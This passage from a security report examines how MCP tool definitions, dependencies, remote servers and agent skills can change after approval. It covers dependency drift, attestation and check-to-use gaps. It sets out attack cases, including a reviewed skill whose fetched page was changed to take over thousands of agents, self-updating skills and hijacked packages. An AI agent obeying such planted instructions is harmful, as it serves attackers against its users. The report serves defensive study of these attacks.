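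The SDK project is right that a dishonest server can withhold a change notice, so clients shouldn't rely on notices. But clients can compare definitions without the server's cooperation, so this objection doesn't apply to requiring that comparison. A better objection is that no specification can force a developer to follow it.

MCP's Security Interest Group is currently responsible for this question. Its charter leaves open whether a change after approval counts as versioning, re-approval or a security event. The answer would largely determine who does the work. Versioning would fall mainly to suppliers and the registry, re-approval to clients, and security events to the administrators who monitor them. The group can't decide alone, because it passes validated proposals to the working group responsible for the subject, and other groups run the registry and design tool annotations.

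Kraishan argues for giving this job to the registry, which can record a change once for everybody, including users whose clients never check. After attacks showed that a stable name can hide changed contents, package catalogues introduced versions that nobody can alter and records of where a package came from. Kraishan proposes that the MCP registry store a version of each tool definition, publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form, and treat a move to a different host as a change that needs fresh consent.

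The last of these would rarely interrupt users. The census counted 441 such moves among 37,160 version changes, so a client that asked about each one would do so at roughly one update in 84. Most of those questions would be about routine moves.

Storing tool definitions in the registry would help less with remote servers, because a dishonest supplier could register one description and send clients another. Only a client that compared the two would notice. Many companies also run private servers that never appear in a public registry. Kraishan accepts that registry changes will take time and advises clients to start pinning host addresses and packages now.

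### The case for clients and administrators

The client is the best place to check for changes, whatever else the protocol and registry provide. Only the client has both the approved definition and the exact text about to reach the model, and it can compare them and withhold the tool if they differ, without help from the supplier or the registry. Within the client, the application has to ask whether the two match, but an SDK could do the comparison. This is compatible with LangChain's aim of passing information on exactly, because computing a hash doesn't alter the text.

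Host developers have good reason to hesitate, because people dislike being interrupted. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if the 25 applications asked for approval before every call to a tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. The share of pairs in which a destructive call runs unapproved would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, but users would face questions in 82.6% of the pairs involving tools that had looked destructive and weren't, up from 32.5%. Asking only when a definition changes would interrupt users far less, but it would protect only those who had reviewed the tool in the first place.

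Companies have good reason to leave the decision to administrators. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, warns that users may not understand security prompts and may tire of them. It advises organisations to keep a list of approved servers, verify signatures and hashes, and regularly review and re-certify the servers. It also suggests locking the client's settings so ordinary users can't turn confirmation off. Administrators know which data their company can risk exposing, which a protocol or client generally can't determine.

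Periodic re-certification can't replace an automatic comparison, however. If a company re-certifies its servers every quarter, a description rewritten the day after a review could steer its agents for three months. People who install a server at home usually have no administrator, and administrators can act only on changes they know about. ChatGPT's workspaces already keep the approved definitions and can show what has changed, but OpenAI leaves it to the administrator to check.

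## What a matching hash cannot show: dependencies, remote services and fetched content

A client that pins the invoice tool hashes its whole definition at approval and checks the hash again before the model reads the definition. If the hashes match, the administrator knows that the model is reading the approved text. But that text only describes a program, which uses other people's packages, services and data, and any of these can change while the definition stays the same.

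An administrator can extend the hash to some of these.

| What the administrator pins | What a match shows | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's definition | The model reads the approved text | The server's code, whenever the supplier likes |
| The server's package | The supplier's own code is the approved code | The packages it depends on, when their maintainers release new versions |
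| Every installed package | All the server's code on the user's machine is the approved code | The remote services that the code calls, and the data they return |
| A skill's folder | The instructions and scripts are the approved ones | Pages and packages that the agent fetches while using the skill |

For a server on the supplier's own machine, the client can't get past the first row, because it has no package to hash.

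### One release, 15 sets of dependencies

The clearest evidence on dependencies comes from *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026). It reports that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, examined the MCP servers on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one fixed release of a server. Nobody edited the configuration, but over five weeks that server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for the signed tokens that programs use to log in, and the MCP development kit.

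Code in any of these packages runs with the server's access. In one week, the servers on the workstation connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including one that controlled the firewall. A new version of the cryptography library can leave every tool definition unchanged, so a client that pinned only definitions could have missed such an update.

### Why the version pin did not bind the dependencies

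A package usually doesn't contain the other packages it needs. It lists them, often with a range of acceptable versions, and the installer picks one that fits. Each of those packages has a list of its own, so the installer repeats the process until it has everything. If the invoice server ran on the user's machine, two installations in the same week might look like this:

```
Pinned in the configuration:      invoice-server 2.4.0
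Listed by invoice-server 2.4.0:   web-library 3.1 or later

Installed on Monday:              invoice-server 2.4.0, web-library 3.1
Installed on Friday:              invoice-server 2.4.0, web-library 3.2
```

The installer obeyed the pin and the list both times. The results differ because the maintainers of `web-library` released version 3.2 on Thursday.

A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, and ideally a hash of each. One community server in Corelight's lab came with a lockfile. But the coding assistants started their servers with uvx, a program that downloads and runs Python packages. It installed from the looser list instead of the lockfile, so about 60 packages could change whenever uvx reinstalled the server's packages.

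An assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an existing environment, but the server was still rebuilt about once every couple of days, leaving 19 builds of the same release in the cache. Each rebuild could install a hijacked package, which may be online for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it. If a malicious release stayed up for three hours and a server rebuilt at a random moment once every two days, the chance of installing it would be 3 in 48, or about 6%. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through software packages, hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

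The same mechanism can break a server by accident. In August 2025, an automatic update to a dependency broke an MCP server for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to a discussion in the Lean community (2025). The fix changed the required version of the MCP development kit from "1.12.3 or later" to exactly 1.12.3. This sets the kit's version but not the versions of the packages it depends on. Chen and colleagues saw three tools change after a reinstallation for this kind of reason.

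Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, at every start or whenever somebody installed the server or built its container. The sample is small and not random, and Lagermann's remark that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server is anecdotal. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a larger study of coding agents' configuration files, found that 260 of 1,063 setups with MCP configuration (24.5%) named a package without a version. That count leaves out setups like Corelight's, which named a version and still drifted.

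Scripts in skills have the same weakness. A Python script can list the packages it needs in a comment, and the program that runs the script installs them. Li et al. describe a demonstration from January 2026 in which the security company SafeDep used an unpinned package in such a list. At review the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. Its author could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would install it without any change to the skill's own files. Language models that write skills also sometimes invent package names. Li et al. cite cases in which attackers registered the invented names, so the code that ran was the attackers'.

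### Freezing the whole installation

Corelight then froze five servers. For each, it chose one commit (a recorded state of the source code) and installed the server once from a lockfile with hashes. It started the installed copy directly instead of through uvx and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and Zorz reports that each one's list of installed packages always matched the list from the day of installation.

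This is roughly the expected result, since nothing in the arrangement should download new code. The test confirms that no forgotten update routine did. But it compared package lists, so it can't show whether the frozen code was safe to begin with or whether the management systems the code connected to had changed.

Containers are another way to freeze a server, because a container image usually holds the program together with its dependencies. If the client pins the image's hash, it pins everything inside. But building the next image can pull in 23 new versions at once unless the build uses a lockfile.

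### What frozen code misses

On the day Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have installed, and some of those were security-sensitive. The gap grows as developers release newer versions. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), a study of a large catalogue of Java packages, calls a pin "stale" if a newer version existed when the developer released the software that contains it. Developers usually ship security fixes in small releases, and a pin blocks those fixes along with other updates.

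Automatic updates therefore deliver both security fixes and hijacked packages, and a lockfile blocks both, so someone has to decide when to accept new versions. Lagermann checks every night for known vulnerabilities in the servers he maintains. If he finds one, he publishes an update with a list of changes the next morning. Docker's reviews of proposed updates, described earlier, are another way to decide.

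Every update to a lockfile is also a change after approval, and it's much harder to review than a reworded description. An administrator can read one new sentence in a few seconds, but nobody is going to read the source code of 40 packages, so in practice the decision depends on lists of known vulnerabilities and the maintainers' reputations. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) finds even that support lacking for MCP servers, which have no vulnerability database of their own and no standard configuration file for a scanner to look for. This overstates the problem a little, because general databases cover the ordinary packages a server depends on, and at least one lists postmark-mcp. They're much less help with a server that exists only at a web address.

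A matching hash can't show that a marketplace has withdrawn a skill, either. Li et al. describe a malicious skill on the marketplace skills.sh that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The platforms took it down within twelve hours of a report, but copies remained on users' machines and in other catalogues. Those copies were identical to what people had installed, so a hash check would have passed them. Li et al. point out that the skill format has no channel for sending revocations to installed copies.

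### Code on someone else's machine

Freezing works only if the code runs where the user can inspect it. A client can hash the messages it receives from a remote server, but not the program that produced them.

A server can't prove that its code is unchanged by reporting a hash of it, because a supplier who had changed the program could keep sending the approved value. The hash of the API contract in ETDI has the same weakness, because the publisher computes it. The supplier also decides which machine answers requests, and Kraishan found 370 registry entries that had moved to a different host under the same name.

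Remote attestation addresses this problem by removing the supplier's control over the measurement. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that isolates a program even from the operating system. If the invoice supplier ran its server in one, a check might go like this.

1. When the server starts, the trusted environment computes a hash of its initial code and data. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
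2. The client sends a random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old reply.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. The signing key is one that the client can trace to the processor's manufacturer.
4. The client checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with a reference value for the approved program.

The client can leave the last step to a separate verifier. In the Internet Engineering Task Force's terminology, which *TrustMee* (2026) follows, the attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it and the relying party acts on the verdict. *TrustMee* proposes that the attester also supply the code needed to check its evidence. That could make verification easier to set up, but the client would still have to know which measurement to accept.

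### What remote attestation would and would not prove

A successful check is evidence that the remote machine launched the approved software in a genuine trusted environment, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for AI systems that help assess grant applications. The paper adds that this evidence is only as strong as the processor's protections, the list of approved measurements and the manufacturer's service for vouching for its chips. Attestation would still be a large improvement for a remote MCP server, because the client currently has no evidence about the server's code.

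The measurement covers only the code and data the program launched with, so a server that loads its tool descriptions or business rules from a database after starting can change them without changing the measurement. The invoices are probably also in a database outside the trusted environment. The supplier could also answer the checks from a machine running the approved program and handle the calls on another, unless the report is tied to the client's own connection.

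A trustworthy reference value is hard to obtain. *They don't care about this* (2026), which examines whether outsiders can rebuild the programs that run in trusted environments, notes that deriving one means auditing the source code and compiling it. Most users can't do that, and some suppliers don't publish their source code. An administrator who takes the reference value from the supplier learns that the supplier is running the program it says it is running, but not whether the program is any good.

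Attestation also does not determine when a new approval is needed. Each new release of the server has a new measurement, so the administrator must either approve every release, as with pinning, or accept any measurement the supplier has signed.

"Attestation" is also used more loosely. The admission check from Metere, described earlier, verifies a signed document about a server but doesn't measure the running program, so a supplier could change the server's code and keep the document.

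### Skills that contain only an address

Skills are text files on the user's disk, but a skill can tell the agent to get the rest of its instructions from somewhere else. Suppose the expense-report skill has the agent look up the current mileage rates on a web page before it fills in a claim. A hash of the skill's folder covers the page's address but not its contents, so whoever controls the page can replace the rates or add instructions, and the hash will still match.

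In June 2026, researchers at Air Security demonstrated this on real users. They wrote a skill with harmless files and submitted it to an open-source collection, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. They then advertised it on Instagram to people such as designers and marketers. The skill sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they changed the page after the review. Li et al. observe that a hash of the skill's own files would have stayed the same throughout. Every scanner that examined the skill passed it. The researchers report gaining control of more than 26,000 agents, though The Hacker News (2026) notes that the figures for scale come only from Air Security.

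Anthropic's documentation warns that skills which fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after the skill has been vetted, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide for skill writers, gives the same warning and advises users to check each outside address against the skill's stated purpose. This check is worth doing, but a one-time review can't detect later changes to the content.

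Some skills download new versions of themselves. Snyk's *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill ran every few hours without supervision, checked for a newer version and copied the new files over the old ones. Moltbook's operator could in effect have given instructions to the agents of all 1.5 million users. Pinning would work here if the client compared hashes before each use, because the update replaces files inside the skill's folder. It would fail if the agent read the new instructions straight from the web.

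### How many skills fetch content

Published counts run from under 3% to over half.

| Source of the count | What counts | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Loading outside code or instructions that could control the agent | 3,984 | 2.9% |
| Air Security, cited by Li et al. | Referring to an outside source of instructions that might change | 142,836 | 12.5% |
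| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Fetching and processing untrusted outside content | 3,984 | 17.7% |
| PromptArmor | Using any outside address or package | 1,046,413 | 52.1% |

The count from PromptArmor, a security company, is the largest but the least useful for this purpose, because a skill can mention a web address without getting instructions from it. The count includes skills that only send data to an outside address, and links to well-known cloud services.

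The 2.9% and 12.5% figures are the most relevant to instructions that change after approval. They differ partly because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, while Air Security looked at a collection about 36 times as large. The definitions also differ, since a reference to online documentation may count as a source of instructions even if that page doesn't control the agent. Even the lower figure is too high to dismiss, and the 17,822 skills behind the higher one account for 6.7 million installations.

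Popular skills do this somewhat less often. Among the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, 2% loaded outside code or instructions and 9% fetched untrusted content. Both rates were much higher among confirmed malicious skills, at 21% and 54%, but the behaviour is a poor test of malice. On ClawHub, about 116 skills (2.9%) loaded outside code or instructions, while only about 16 of the 76 malicious ones (21%) did. A client that refused every such skill would mostly refuse skills that nobody has shown to be harmful.

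Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that developers make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. A hash of the folder would then cover all the instructions, but the mileage rates in it would go out of date, much as frozen packages do. Li et al. suggest, among other measures, blocking connections to addresses that a skill hasn't declared. This would stop a hidden script from contacting a stranger's server. It probably wouldn't have stopped Air Security's demonstration, because the skill could have openly declared the documentation page's address.

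Even a skill that fetches nothing can have different effects under the same hash, because hosts can interpret its text differently. For example, a skill may list the tools it is allowed to use. Li et al. found that Claude Code uses this list when authorising tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. An administrator who tested the skill in Claude Code and deployed it with the SDK might wrongly believe its tools were restricted.

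### Data that changes after the agent has checked it

The data an agent works on can also change during a task. Suppose an agent looks up a supplier's bank details and pays an invoice two minutes later. If somebody edits the details in between, the agent may use the outdated record and pay the wrong account, even though the lookup and payment tools both have their approved definitions and run their approved code. This is again a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, but here the agent does the checking and the gap may last only seconds.

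*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and removed those that tested prompt injection or needed only one tool call, which left 66. They then checked each task's correct sequence of calls by hand and found that 56 of the 66 included a call that read something and a later call that assumed it hadn't changed. They named the resulting set of tasks TOCTOU-Bench, after the usual abbreviation for "time of check to time of use".

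They tried three countermeasures.

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls.** A language model labelled risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor watched for them. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's correct solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
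- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the check and the action happen together. In the tasks set in the messaging service Slack, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, so a few tasks either way would change the result substantially. The researchers had also hand-labelled 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the 12%. Fusing tools looks the most promising of the three, but it shortens the gap without closing it and applies only to pairs that the monitor has recognised. The study counted opportunities for harm and did not stage attacks.

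The later paper *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a narrower version of the problem in agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change between the moment the agent picks a button and the moment it clicks. This gap falls inside a single action, so fusing two tool calls wouldn't remove it. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and placed only two in the category for these gaps. Rashidi argues that researchers study them separately from threats to MCP, even though both involve relying on a state that someone checked earlier. A rug pull exploits this reliance on an earlier check.

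### Checking for any change or for the changes that matter

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment, which compared ways of checking, just before an agent acts, whether its planned action is still safe. In the paper's example, an agent plans to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, for wider use. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, and the record is at version 17.

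| What happens before the agent acts | Block after any change in the system | Block if the record's version changed | Block if the conditions no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds an unrelated note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| An audit updates the record to version 18, and it still qualifies | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Validation fails, and the record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

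The researchers built 16 operations of this kind on a real database and timed the competing changes to land in the gap. Without an effective check, 45.5% of the scripted actions ended in an unsafe change. All three rules in the table reduced that to zero for the conditions they had specified, but the rules differed greatly in how much harmless work they stopped. Among actions that were still safe after a harmless change, blocking after any change stopped all of them, comparing the record's version stopped 80%, and checking the conditions stopped none.

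Checking conditions can miss hazards that the written conditions don't mention, a weakness the first results don't show. The researchers added five such hazards, and all five got through. A rule that looks at one record can easily miss a fact stored in another table or held by an outside service. The experiment also forced a conflicting change into the gap, so its percentages don't indicate how often agents meet such conflicts in ordinary use.

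The trade-off is much like the one between pinning and SchemaCaps. Comparing versions blocks a lot of harmless work, while checking conditions protects only against problems that someone anticipated and wrote a condition for.

Zheng and colleagues tested two forms of the version comparison, one in which the agent's software kept track of the version it had shown the model, and one in which the model wrote the expected version into its request. The first form let no unsafe changes through, but the second let them through in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the changed record. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave a version other than the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its requests.
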